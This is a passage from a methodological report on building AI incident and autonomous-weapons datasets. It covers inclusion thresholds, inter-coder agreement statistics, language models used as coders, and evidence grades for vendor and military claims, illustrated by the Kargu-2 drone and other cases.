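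Harm to society may not be visible in any one person's life. In one incident in the database, YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result, but it is hard to say whether any single viewer was harmed. Paeth and colleagues include such cases but consider them perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare, and they do not settle how to verify the harm. The current guide is stricter and counts statistical disparities without identifiable events as issues rather than incidents, so an editor might classify the YouTube case differently today.

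Some facts are missing because only the developer has them. Others are permanently lost, such as those recorded only in a log that was destroyed, and even a law requiring companies to report wouldn't recover them.

When facts about an incident are missing, Paeth and colleagues recommend "confidence modifiers". These come from a classification of the technical causes of failures, in which annotators mark each cause as known or potential. Annotators also save the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning, so a later reader can upgrade or downgrade the entry. When they wrote, annotators had classified 188 incidents this way, about a quarter of the database.

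The examples are convincing, and several of the researchers had edited incident records for years. But they deliberately chose difficult cases and didn't count how many incidents each problem affects, or test whether variants or confidence modifiers make the data more accurate. Their cases are a good list of situations for a codebook to cover, but they can't show which ones distort the totals most.

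### Broad inclusion or a severity threshold

The case for including minor events is that they can warn of serious ones. A robot that nearly hits someone today may have the same fault as one that kills someone next year. Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. A faulty program that refuses one person a loan does limited harm, but 10,000 such refusals could keep a whole neighborhood from owning homes. Users can also filter out minor events later, but they can't recover events that nobody recorded.

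One reason to set a threshold is the work of reviewing incidents. Austin received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos between July 2024 and early March 2026, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Those complaints cover one company in one city, and an editor would have to check each one for harm. A threshold also makes records more comparable, because a fatal crash will probably make the news almost anywhere, while a blocked driveway will probably make the news only if a local reporter has little else to cover.

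The difficulty is setting the threshold. Perset and Aranda define a serious incident as one that involves death, serious harm to health, property or rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The blocked ambulance in Austin would probably not qualify, because the delay was brief. Perset and Aranda let each country decide what "serious" means, so two countries could apply the same definition and report very different totals.

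A dataset can avoid much of this dispute by including minor events and recording how severe each one was. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a severity field. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) has 29 fields, and severity is one of the seven that are mandatory. The severity levels run from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster.

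That list combines whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been. A user who treated it as a five-step scale would rank the near-crash of a passenger plane below a dented car, because the near-crash would count only as a serious hazard. Recording the two in separate fields would prevent this mistake. In their 2024 paper, Perset and Aranda had already listed severity and whether the harm materialized as separate dimensions.

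A dataset can include many events without documenting each one in full. Editors with little time could write full records for serious events and for near misses that could have killed someone, and give the rest a single line with the date, the system involved and a link to the source. If a fault behind one of these shorter entries later causes a death, an investigator can go back and fill in the details.

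## Coding the records and testing whether coders agree

Two people who read the same brochure for an attack drone may disagree about whether the drone selects its own targets. If this happens often, a count of autonomous weapons depends on who did the coding. Dataset builders can measure how often coders disagree with blind double coding, in which two coders fill in the same records without seeing each other's answers.

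### From draft codebook to published result

The builder starts by drafting the codebook. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, presents a general framework for describing AI harm. CSET tells users to specify the framework's components in enough detail to extract the information they need, and to allow for the limits of their sources. If news reports almost never include the information a field requires, coders will leave the field blank or guess, however well the codebook defines it.

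Two coders then pilot the draft on perhaps 20 records, including some that are hard to code, and discuss every disagreement. A pilot can catch flaws like one in the codebook for CSET's harm taxonomy, where a field records whether an event was a test by "developers, producers or researchers" but the definition below it refers to "developers, producers or journalists". Two coders could reasonably code a test by a newspaper differently, and a pilot that included one would probably expose the mismatch.

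After fixing the draft, the builder draws a random sample of the remaining records, because a hand-picked sample might contain mostly easy cases. Both coders then code the sample without seeing each other's answers. They should use the same sources, because otherwise the comparison mixes differences in judgment with differences in what each coder found.

The builder then computes agreement for each field and reads the disagreements. Some are slips, such as a mistyped year. Others occur because a rule in the codebook can be read two ways, so the builder revises it and the coders recode every record it affects. The next test needs a fresh sample because the coders will remember the cases they argued about.

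This takes less time than coding the whole dataset twice. At five minutes per value, a second coder would need about 42 hours to code five components of autonomy for 100 weapons.

The published result should give the agreement for each field, the number of records tested and, ideally, both coders' original answers. An average across fields can hide poor agreement on an important one. If coders agree 99% of the time on nine easy fields, such as the maker's name, and 50% of the time on autonomy, the average is 94%.

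### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two coders judge whether each of 100 systems is autonomous:

| | Coder B: autonomous | Coder B: not autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: autonomous** | 8 | 5 |
| **Coder A: not autonomous** | 5 | 82 |

The two coders gave the same answer for 8 + 82 = 90 of the 100 systems, so percent agreement is 90%. This figure can be misleading, because two coders who never opened the sources would also agree on most systems if both usually answered "not autonomous".

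Cohen's kappa allows for this. Each coder marked 13 systems as autonomous and 87 as not. If they had handed out those answers at random, they would both have said "autonomous" for 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of systems and "not autonomous" for 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7%. Chance agreement is the sum, 77.4%. With P_o for observed agreement and P_e for chance agreement, the formula is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.900 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.56

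Kappa is 1 if coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Here the coders achieved 56% of the possible improvement over chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, here 10%. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, which alpha calculates from both coders' answers pooled together. The pool contains 200 answers, 26 of them "autonomous" and 174 "not autonomous". The probability that two answers drawn from it differ is

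D_e = (2 × 26 × 174) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.227

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.100 / 0.227, or about 0.56, almost the same as kappa. Alpha also works with three or more coders, records that some coders skipped, and ordered scales.

With only 100 systems, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.56 runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. On a widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", so the interval covers both ranges and part of the one below. These labels are conventions and don't account for how the data will be used. A kappa of 0.56 may be good enough for a rough map of the market but far too low for a list that a government uses to ban products.

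Readers also can't tell from a single number why the coders disagreed. If coder A had marked all ten disputed systems as autonomous and coder B had marked none of them, agreement would still be 90% and kappa would be 0.57. But this pattern would suggest that A reads the definition more broadly than B, which a clearer rule could fix. Publishing the full two-by-two table lets readers see whether the disagreements run mostly in one direction.

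### Rare categories

Kappa drops when one answer is rare, even if the coders disagree on the same number of records. In each row below, two coders disagree on ten of 100 systems, and each coder answers yes for five of those ten.

| Both say autonomous | Both say not | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 90% | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 82 | 90% | 77.4% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 89 | 90% | 88.7% | 0.11 |
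| 0 | 90 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The low kappa values reflect a real weakness in the data, though some researchers treat them as a defect of kappa because the coders made the same number of conflicting decisions each time. In the third row, at least one coder marked 11 systems as autonomous, but they agreed on only one of them. A user can therefore learn very little from these records about which systems are autonomous, even though the coders agreed on 90% of their decisions.

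Agreement on the rare answer is worth reporting separately. In the 8-and-82 case, the coders answered "autonomous" 26 times in total, and 16 of those answers (62%) matched the other coder's. For "not autonomous", 94% matched.

The two coders would also publish the same total, 13 autonomous systems, although only eight systems appear on both lists. Someone who needs only the total might never notice the disagreement, but it matters a lot to someone who uses the list to decide which weapons to inspect, because five of the 13 names depend on which coder made it.

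If a category is rare, a random sample of 100 records may contain only two or three cases. The builder can add extra records that a keyword search or the first coder flagged as likely cases. Kappa will usually be higher than in the full dataset, because the category is less rare in the sample. The builder should explain how they drew the sample, and weight the results back to the full dataset before giving an overall figure. If both coders put every record in the same category, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, so the builder can report only the percentage agreement.

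### Ordered levels and ranges

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a five-level autonomy scale, confusing Level 4 with Level 5 would count as much as confusing Level 1 with Level 5. Weighted kappa gives larger gaps a larger penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted kappa can penalize a disagreement by the number of levels between the two answers or by the square of that number. Suppose coder A gives ten agents the levels 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and coder B gives the same agents 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 4. They agree on five agents and are one level apart on the other five. Ordinary kappa is 0.38. Weighted kappa is 0.68 with the unsquared penalty and 0.86 with the squared one.

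All three values are correct, so a builder who chooses the penalty after seeing the results could make the coding look much better. The builder should choose it beforehand, based on how people will use the field. If a regulator treats Level 4 and above differently, a disagreement between Levels 3 and 4 matters more than one between Levels 1 and 2, and the most useful measure is ordinary kappa for whether each record is Level 4 or above.

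Ranges, such as the AI Agent Index's L1 to L4 for Claude Code, also need to be split into a lowest and a highest level. If one coder enters "L1–L4" and another "L1–L5", a comparison of the text counts this as complete disagreement. Comparing the two levels separately shows that the coders agree on the lowest and differ by one level on the highest.

### What existing checks establish

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, each of seven experts was responsible for certain categories of fields rather than certain agents, so one person could interpret a field the same way for all 30 agents. But if that person misunderstood the field, all 30 entries could be wrong in the same way.

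At least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The team found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%) and resolved them through discussion. The reviewers were checking existing entries rather than coding from scratch, so the remaining 97.3% does not measure agreement between coders. A reviewer who sees "L1–L4" with a plausible explanation may accept it, even if the same person would have written "L2–L4" on a blank form. The check is good at finding wrong dates and broken links, but much weaker at finding judgments that a second expert would have made differently.

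The total also mixes easy and hard fields. If half the discrepancies had been in the autonomy field, the annotators would have disagreed about more than half of the 30 agents, and the overall rate would still be 2.7%. Many entries are free text, averaging 14 words, so kappa would make sense only after someone sorted the answers into categories.

The team then had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, search the web for each field, propose an answer with a confidence rating, and list any discrepancies with the existing entry. An annotator compared the two versions and checked the sources by hand. This probably caught some factual errors, but it doesn't measure how closely two people would agree. For a dataset this small, the best test would be to have a second person code the fields that need judgment for all 30 agents, without seeing the existing answers, because a sample of ten agents would give only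 ten answers per field.

Ten cases can establish little about whether coders agree, as a survey of AI research agents shows. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 26 works about software that carries out parts of scientific research. One coder read the full papers. A second then coded ten randomly chosen systems blind, on the four dimensions the team considered most subjective. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method for small samples.

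| Dimension | Agreement | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Released artifacts, such as code and prompts | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| How the system checks that ideas are new | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Whether the paper discloses how results were selected | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Autonomy level | 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |

The intervals would be somewhat narrower if they applied only to these 26 works, because the sample includes more than a third of them. Still, the evidence that autonomy is harder to code than artifacts is weaker than the 50% and 90% figures suggest. Both figures come from the same ten systems, and if the two dimensions were equally hard to code, a gap this large would arise by chance at least one time in eight. Autonomy is plausibly harder, though, because a level of autonomy is more difficult to recognize than a link to published code.

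The second coder also read only the abstracts. A disagreement might therefore mean that the codebook is vague, or that the relevant fact appeared only in the full paper. The high agreement on artifacts is odd, because Ding and colleagues write that abstracts rarely mention released code. Based on the test, they sensibly treat autonomy levels as coarse labels and the rates for the two middle dimensions as rough indications. But the test can't show whether the first coder read the full papers correctly.

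CSET's procedure for the AI Incident Database is closer to the ideal. According to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two annotators independently classify every incident, colleagues review the results, and a random selection gets a further quality check. The database keeps separate sets of classifications for individual annotators, and its *CSETv1_Annotator-3* describes the same fields for another annotator. Neither page gives an agreement rate. The database's *Incident 4*, the public record of a fatal Uber crash in Arizona, lists two editions of CSET's taxonomy. It shows only one set of answers for the second edition, which the two annotators used, so a reader can't tell whether the annotators initially disagreed.

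Agreement has to be calculated from the answers annotators gave before the review. The database's full contents can be downloaded, and if they include both annotators' answers, anyone could match them by incident number and compute kappa for every field. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET classifications. If two annotators agreed on 90% of 214 incidents, the confidence interval would run from about 85% to 93%, far narrower than the interval for ten research agents.

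Anyone measuring agreement between CSET's annotators would have to decide how to treat "maybe", which many CSET fields allow. Counting "yes" and "maybe" as a full disagreement would make the annotators look less consistent than they are, while dropping every "maybe" would remove the hardest cases. In CSET's autonomy field, Autonomy1 means a system works without simultaneous human oversight, and Autonomy3 means a person makes the decisions. The AI Agent Index numbers its levels in the opposite direction, so a user who merged the two datasets without recoding would rank CSET's most autonomous systems as the least autonomous.

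### Language models as coders

People can't easily keep up with the volume of news about AI, so language models now do much of the work of finding and classifying incidents. The OECD's monitor uses models for both tasks, and several research projects use them to code incidents that others collected. The models' coding needs the same tests as a new human coder's.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses Claude Sonnet to code the whole AI Incident Database. The model first summarizes each incident and assigns types of risk and harm. It then rates the severity of each harm using only structured facts from the first step, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The tool also stores a short reason for each decision.

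Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Errors were more common for qualitative harms, such as damage to civil rights, than for harms reported in numbers. Mylius called the patterns in the data "illustrative" until further testing. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the results as its AI Incident Tracker, now describes the tool's agreement with an expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts. This comparison probably overstates the tool's reliability, because a consensus evens out individual mistakes, so a typical expert should agree with the consensus more often than with one other expert.

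*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas for separate decisions. The model Claude 3.5 Haiku classified incidents by whether they matched two questions, one about autonomous vehicle crashes and one about chatbots and self-harm. It classified separately whether each incident involved the right subject and whether the right kind of event occurred, and a full match required both. Three people coded a sample for the vehicle question, and four people coded one for the chatbot question.

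| Question | Decision | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicles | Right event | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vehicles | Full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots | Right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots | Right event | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots | Full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. But it was much worse than people at recognizing the right kind of vehicle event, which the full-match figure doesn't show. People also had trouble with some decisions, so replacing the model with one person wouldn't necessarily produce better data.

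The test was small, and Mengesha and colleagues call it a sanity check. In one comparison on chatbots, the model and a person agreed perfectly on full matches, but the researchers don't rely on this result because seeing the model's answers may have influenced the person. They also sampled full matches, partial matches and non-matches separately. Matches were therefore more common in the sample than in the database, so the kappas may not hold for the whole database. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old and fairly small model, and newer ones may well do better, but builders still have to test the model they use.

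Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the model counted the right thing. The chatbot question concerned people seeking support about suicide or self-harm, but three of the model's 12 full matches for 2025 were reports of safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers. The codebook needs to define whether a tester counts as a person seeking support.

Instructions for a model need a pilot test, just as a codebook does. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) describes using a model to identify the work tasks involved in 286 incidents. On a random sample of 100 incidents, agreement fell short of the reference level the researchers had set. They changed the instructions so that both the task and the economic sector had to match, then applied them to the full set. A builder who revises instructions this way should test them on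 new incidents, because they may fit only the 100 that prompted the changes.

When a model searches for cases, its errors are harder to see. Suppose it screens 1,000 stories a day and keeps 30. If 1% of the 970 discarded stories describe real incidents, the dataset loses about ten incidents a day, or one for every three stories it keeps. Checking the 30 kept stories can't reveal the missed incidents, so the hand-coded sample must also include discarded stories.

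### Shared errors and changing versions

Some projects have several models vote on how to code each record. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three models independently sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or marked them as out of scope. If each of three models is wrong about 10% of yes-or-no decisions and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time even though the models always agree.

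Models are likely to make the same mistake when the source is misleading. If a headline calls an ordinary program "AI", three models may all code it as AI. Models from different companies have also probably been trained on much of the same text, so three of them are less independent than three people with different training. Only a comparison with careful human coding can show how much voting among models improves accuracy.

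That comparison should cover each type of source. In the corpus of 6,639 incidents, 342 came from AIAAC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and read like journalism. The study describes its measurement of these harms as weaker than that of security problems. The AIAAC incidents are only 5% of the corpus, so the models could do badly on them without much effect on overall accuracy.

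Using one model to check another raises the same difficulty. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to extract the responses to incidents, such as apologies and lawsuits, from 9,705 news articles. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared the output for 100 random articles with the originals and rated 325 of 375 extracted statements (86.7%) faithful to the source. Most of the errors dropped a qualification or left out who had made a claim, which is a serious change in a dataset of allegations. For example, "the company said it removed the video" might become "the company removed the video".

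Popchanovska and colleagues give a confidence interval of 83% to 90%, which is probably too narrow. The 375 statements came from 74 articles, since the model found no response in the other 26, and one confusing article can produce several errors. The errors were also concentrated in articles that weren't in English, so accuracy for those articles is lower than the average. Having people code a sample of the same 100 articles would show whether the second model missed errors that the first one made.

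Mylius's tool uses "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so a new release can change how the tool rates incidents. A sudden rise in severe incidents might then be caused by the new model. Mengesha and colleagues' program instead logs the exact model name for each run. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question, and their test couldn't measure this because it ran each question only once.

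A dataset builder can keep a fixed set of perhaps 200 hand-coded records and test each new version of the model or its instructions on them before using it to code new cases. If the answers shift, the builder can recode the older records with the new version or mark a series break. Each record should also state which model and instructions produced it.

Readers need to know which values came from a machine. The AI Incident Database labels the MIT categories, shown alongside CSET's, "Machine-Classified". According to ETO's *Documentation*, AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, prominently flags machine-written summaries that no person has reviewed. The OECD also prints the model's reason for each classification. In the OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025), the explanation for one article describes a cat's death as "a harm to a community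 member and property". Readers can then see which part of the definition the model applied and dispute it. Printed reasons make errors easier to find, but they don't show how many there are, because a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

### Correcting a total with a hand-coded sample

A model that makes mistakes can still help produce a good estimate, if people code a random sample of the same records. The builder measures how far the model's share differs from the human share in the sample, then applies the difference to the whole dataset:

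corrected share = model's share in all records + (human share in sample − model's share in sample)

Suppose a model codes 10,000 incidents and marks 2,000 of them (20%) as involving physical injury. People then code a random sample of 500 of these incidents. The model marked 110 of the 500 (22%) and the people marked 90 (18%), so the model's share was 4 percentage points higher than the people's share. Subtracting 4 points from the model's overall 20% gives a corrected estimate of 16%, or about 1,600 incidents.

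The uncertainty depends on how often the model and the human coders disagree. Suppose the coders rejected 35 incidents that the model had marked and added 15 that it had missed. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 13% to 19%. The hand-coded sample alone would give 18%, with a wider interval of about 15% to 21%, so the model's answers add useful information even though one in ten of those in the sample is wrong.

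The correction works only if the sample is random and the human codes are accurate. If the human coders make the same mistakes as the model, those errors will remain in the estimate. The correction also adjusts the total without changing individual records, so a user who downloads the list will still find about 2,000 incidents marked as injuries. Separate estimates for different languages, years or types of harm require enough hand-coded records in each group, because an average correction could be too large for English articles and too small for the rest. The correction has to be recalculated for each new version of the model.

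### When everyone agrees about a brochure

Suppose a manufacturer claims in a brochure that its loitering munition finds and attacks vehicles by itself. Two coders read the brochure separately, and both enter "yes" under "selects targets autonomously". They also agree about every other munition in the dataset, so kappa is 1, and a language model gives the same answers. But the coders and the model all relied on what the manufacturers wrote. If the munition actually waits for an operator to approve each target, all three are wrong about it, and the agreement statistics don't detect the error.

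The same thing can happen with incidents. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a test in which an author and a second expert sorted 20 AI failures by cause and agreed on all 20. The sample is small (the confidence interval for agreement is 84% to 100%), and the paper cites a work by the second expert. More importantly, the second expert worked from short descriptions of the incidents. Both coders put an error by a Waymo car in the same class because the description attributed it to a gap in the company's testing. Their agreement is decent evidence that the classes are clear, but neither coder investigated whether the gap had caused the error.

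A dataset builder can make the munition field more accurate by renaming it "advertised as selecting targets autonomously", since the manufacturer's brochure is good evidence for that. To code a field called "selects targets autonomously", coders need a source that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's word, such as an independent test report, because having a third coder read the brochure wouldn't show whether its claim is true.

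## Checking claims made by vendors and armed forces

Most public information about a weapon or an AI agent comes from the company that sells it or the organization that uses it. Dataset builders can rarely test the product, so they mainly have to judge how much each statement proves.

### Why one company's statements can err in both directions

A company has reason to exaggerate its product's autonomy to customers and investors, because autonomy sounds advanced. It may also want to play autonomy down to a regulator, court or critic, since a human operator who made the decision can share the blame. Armed forces may similarly boast about a new weapon to deter an enemy, then stress human control when journalists ask about the laws of war.

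According to PAX, some arms makers use "autonomy" as a selling point, while others emphasize human decisions, perhaps because of the public debate about autonomous weapons. Israel Aerospace Industries does both for the Mini Harpy, a loitering munition. It has said that the operator can stop an attack until the last moment, but it also offers a "fully autonomous" option.

These statements may be compatible. According to a press report cited in the *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, the Mini Harpy can attack by itself when it homes in on a radar's signals, but an operator guides it when it uses its camera against targets that emit no signal. Keeping only one of the company's statements would leave out one of these modes, so coders need to note which mode and sensor each claim refers to.

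Statements against the speaker's interest are usually better evidence. A drone maker is more believable when it tells investors that its target recognition doesn't work yet than when it tells them it does.

### What the loitering munitions catalogue could establish

Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode, who compiled the catalogue, sorted its 24 weapons by main target: 3 attack radars, 8 attack armored vehicles and 13 attack people. Each entry separately covers attack, human control over targeting, and flight. Footnotes give the source of each statement, so readers can check whether a claim about autonomy comes from the maker.

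The accompanying report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), uses a five-level scale of human control. At the first level, people deliberate about each target before they attack. At the second, they choose from a list the system generates. At the third, they approve a target the system has identified, and at the fourth, they have limited time to veto the system's attack. At the fifth, the system attacks without direct human involvement.

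The report labels the third level "on the loop", although many people would call a weapon that waits for approval "in the loop". Recording the level instead of the label avoids this confusion.

Bode and Watts concluded that most loitering munitions are designed to work with a person in or on the loop. They could describe designs in some detail. For example, the operator of an Israeli Harpy chooses an area and a set of radar frequencies, and the weapon then selects which radar to hit. But Bode and Watts couldn't verify when armed forces run the Harpy, or its camera-equipped successor the Harop, in autonomous or manual mode.

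### Six grades of evidence

An evidence grade shows users how well the sources support a claim. The scale below has a test for each grade and an example of evidence that does not meet the test.

| Grade | Test | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advertised | The maker or owner states publicly that this product has the function | An advertisement for a different product |
| 2. Demonstrated | An independent observer saw the function work, or an independent tester published results | The maker's promotional video |
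| 3. Contracted | A buyer, contract or budget document confirms an order | Reports that several countries are interested |
| 4. Fielded | A named armed force or customer has taken the product into service | A planned delivery date |
| 5. Used | Evidence places the product in a real operation | Proof that one side in a war owns it |
| 6. Autonomous use confirmed | Logs, orders or corroborated operator testimony show that the function was on during the operation | Proof that the product has the function |

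A product can reach a high grade without passing through the lower ones. For example, wreckage may prove that an army used a drone even though the contract is secret and no outsider saw a test.

Evidence for grades 3 to 5 also tends to be about the whole product. An army that orders 500 drones may not have ordered the optional target-recognition software. Each record therefore needs two grades, one for the product and one for the autonomous function. The function gets grade 3, 4 or 5 only if evidence shows that the version ordered, fielded or used included it.

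The same tests apply to AI agents. A product page supports grade 1, and an outside tester's results support grade 2. Grade 6 requires logs from a customer's real work that show the agent acting without approval.

The claims behind a grade belong in a separate table with one row per claim. Each row contains the claim's wording, the speaker, the date, a link to the source and an archived copy of it. It also names the claim's origin, the earliest person or document the coder can trace it to. If new evidence appears, the coder adds a row and revises the grade but keeps the older claims visible.

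### The Kargu-2 record

The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram, four-rotor drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It became famous in 2021, when news outlets reported that it might have hunted people in Libya without human control. The table lists the main claims about the drone, most of them from Watts and Bode's catalogue.

| Date | Who made the claim | Claim | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
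| April 2018 | STM, in a promotional video | Software identifies a parked pickup truck and the drone attacks it | Function: advertised |
| June 2020 | Trade press | Turkey's military has ordered at least 500 | Product: contracted |
| June 2020 | STM, in a press release | Field use has helped its development | Product: fielded, on STM's word |
| March 2021 | UN Panel of Experts | Forces in Libya used such weapons, programmed to attack without a data link | Product: used |
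| June 2021 | STM's chief executive | The drone can't launch fully autonomous attacks | Function: denied |
| July 2021 | STM, in a press release | Operators fully control every mission | Function: denied |

Before the UN report, STM appears to have advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning, a type of machine learning. Its later promotional material mentions neither the two modes nor machine learning, and describes strikes with a human in the loop. The denials also differ from each other. In June 2021 the chief executive said the drone's AI was "mostly" for navigation but also distinguished humans, animals and vehicles. According to the July press release, the drone's autonomy was limited to navigation.

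STM may have changed the product or only its description of it. Neither the advertisements nor the denials show what software the drones in Libya were running in 2020. PAX adds that although STM says it believes a human should be involved, an autonomous attack could still be technically possible.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which was investigating violations of an arms embargo, listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons that Turkey transferred to Libya's UN-recognized government. In a separate passage on how foreign weapons had changed the war, it wrote that the government's forces hunted down convoys and retreating fighters with larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions.

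That sentence covers several weapons and doesn't link any particular attack to the Kargu-2. The Panel gave no place, date or number of casualties for a Kargu-2 attack. A single footnote for the whole discussion of the weapons' impact lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses, the Panel's own analysis and social media, so a reader can't tell which of these supports the statement about programming. The Panel was more explicit about ships suspected of carrying arms, marking each violation as "confirmed" or "highly probable" and giving the number of suspicious signs.

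The statement about programming is also ambiguous. The Panel wrote that the weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". A drone doesn't need a connection either if it flies to coordinates its operator entered before launch, as STM advertised in its 2018 video, and in that case a person has chosen the target. The Panel also described the capability as "fire, forget and find", which suggests that the drone searches for a target itself, but the Panel didn't explain how it knew this.

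Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first people to write about the passage, said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously, "but we know the weapon can". Even that capability is less certain now, because the public evidence for it came largely from STM's advertising, and STM has since denied that the drone has it.

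The Kargu-2 therefore gets grade 5 as a product, with a note that the evidence from Libya has a single origin that outsiders can't check. Autonomous target selection gets grade 1, with a note that the maker later denied it. To reach grade 6, the record would need evidence such as the drone's stored data or the orders given to its operators. The Panel was unlikely to get either, since Turkey didn't give it detailed answers about arms supplies.

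### Ten publications with one origin

A coder who searches for the Libyan attack will find many articles that seem to confirm it, but the three cited here all trace back to the UN Panel's report. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reports the Panel's account, and 1lurer.am (2021), an Armenian news site, repeats The Independent's article. bne IntelliNews's *Turkey 'possibly behind world's first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone'* (2021) retells an article by Kallenborn about the same report.

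The same report is the basis for Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) and *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reprints the passage in its legal casebook, under *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, with a general warning that the facts in its case studies may not always be proven. Two more press stories are in the AI Incident Database. With the George Mason article, that makes ten publications, all of which depend on the Panel for their account of the attack itself.

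Writers stated some details with more certainty as they repeated them. Axios opened by stating that the drone "attacked soldiers" before adding "if confirmed". The George Mason article says the Kargu-2 contributed to casualties, although the Panel did not attribute any casualties to it. Al-Monitor and the catalogue both date the drone's use to March 2020. But the Panel wrote only that the attacks came after the government announced its offensive on March 27, so they may have happened in April or later. The record should give a range of dates that starts on March 27.

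To avoid counting copies, the coder checks whether each article adds a witness, a document or an image that the others lack. An article that adds none of these gets the same origin code as the earlier source, and the dataset reports the number of distinct origins. An article that quotes the UN report and also interviews a soldier who saw the attack would have two origins. Two articles that each quote an unnamed official should count as one origin unless there is evidence that the officials are different people.

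It also helps to specify which part of a claim is in doubt. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 121* describes the Kargu-2 as autonomous and "allegedly remotely used" to hunt soldiers. A reader can't tell whether "allegedly" applies to the attack, the autonomy or both. Grading the product and the function separately avoids this ambiguity.

### Two weapons in Ukraine

A claim about one product can be repeated as a claim about another. Many descriptions of the KUB-BLA, a Russian loitering munition from ZALA Aero, say it uses AI to recognize targets in real time, and PAX repeats this with the word "reportedly". Watts and Bode traced the claim to what appears to be a single source, a 2019 ZALA Aero advertisement for separate recognition software. The company's fact sheet for that software doesn't say that the KUB-BLA uses it.

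Photographs posted in March 2022 appear to show KUB-BLA wreckage in Kyiv, and Russian state media later reported wide use in Ukraine, so the munition gets grade 5 as a product. The AI function doesn't even reach grade 1, because the catalogue found no statement from the maker that this munition has it. If a coder had entered "AI-enabled" and "used in Ukraine" in the same record without separate grades, readers would probably have concluded that Russia had used AI to choose targets in Kyiv.

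The OECD monitor's September 2026 record of Ukraine's Sargan 3000 sea drone, described earlier, has the same weakness. The destruction of a Russian vessel supports grade 5 for the boat if the press reports are accurate, but its target selection gets no grade. A statement by the maker or the Ukrainian navy that the boat picks its own targets would raise that function only to grade 1.

### Enforcement against false AI claims

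Regulators and prosecutors can demand internal records that dataset builders never see, so their cases sometimes reveal how much human work an "AI" product needs. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the restaurant technology company Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for drive-through orders. Presto claimed the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but most orders needed human help.

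In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers overseas were completing them by hand and that the app's automation rate was effectively zero. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false claims about using AI.

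These cases also need origin and status fields, because an indictment contains allegations and a settlement contains a regulator's findings, which no court has tested. If a court or regulator later establishes that people did the work, the coder should lower the function's grade and keep the original advertisement, with its date, in the claims table. Regulators pursue only a few companies, so the absence of a case is not evidence that a claim is true.

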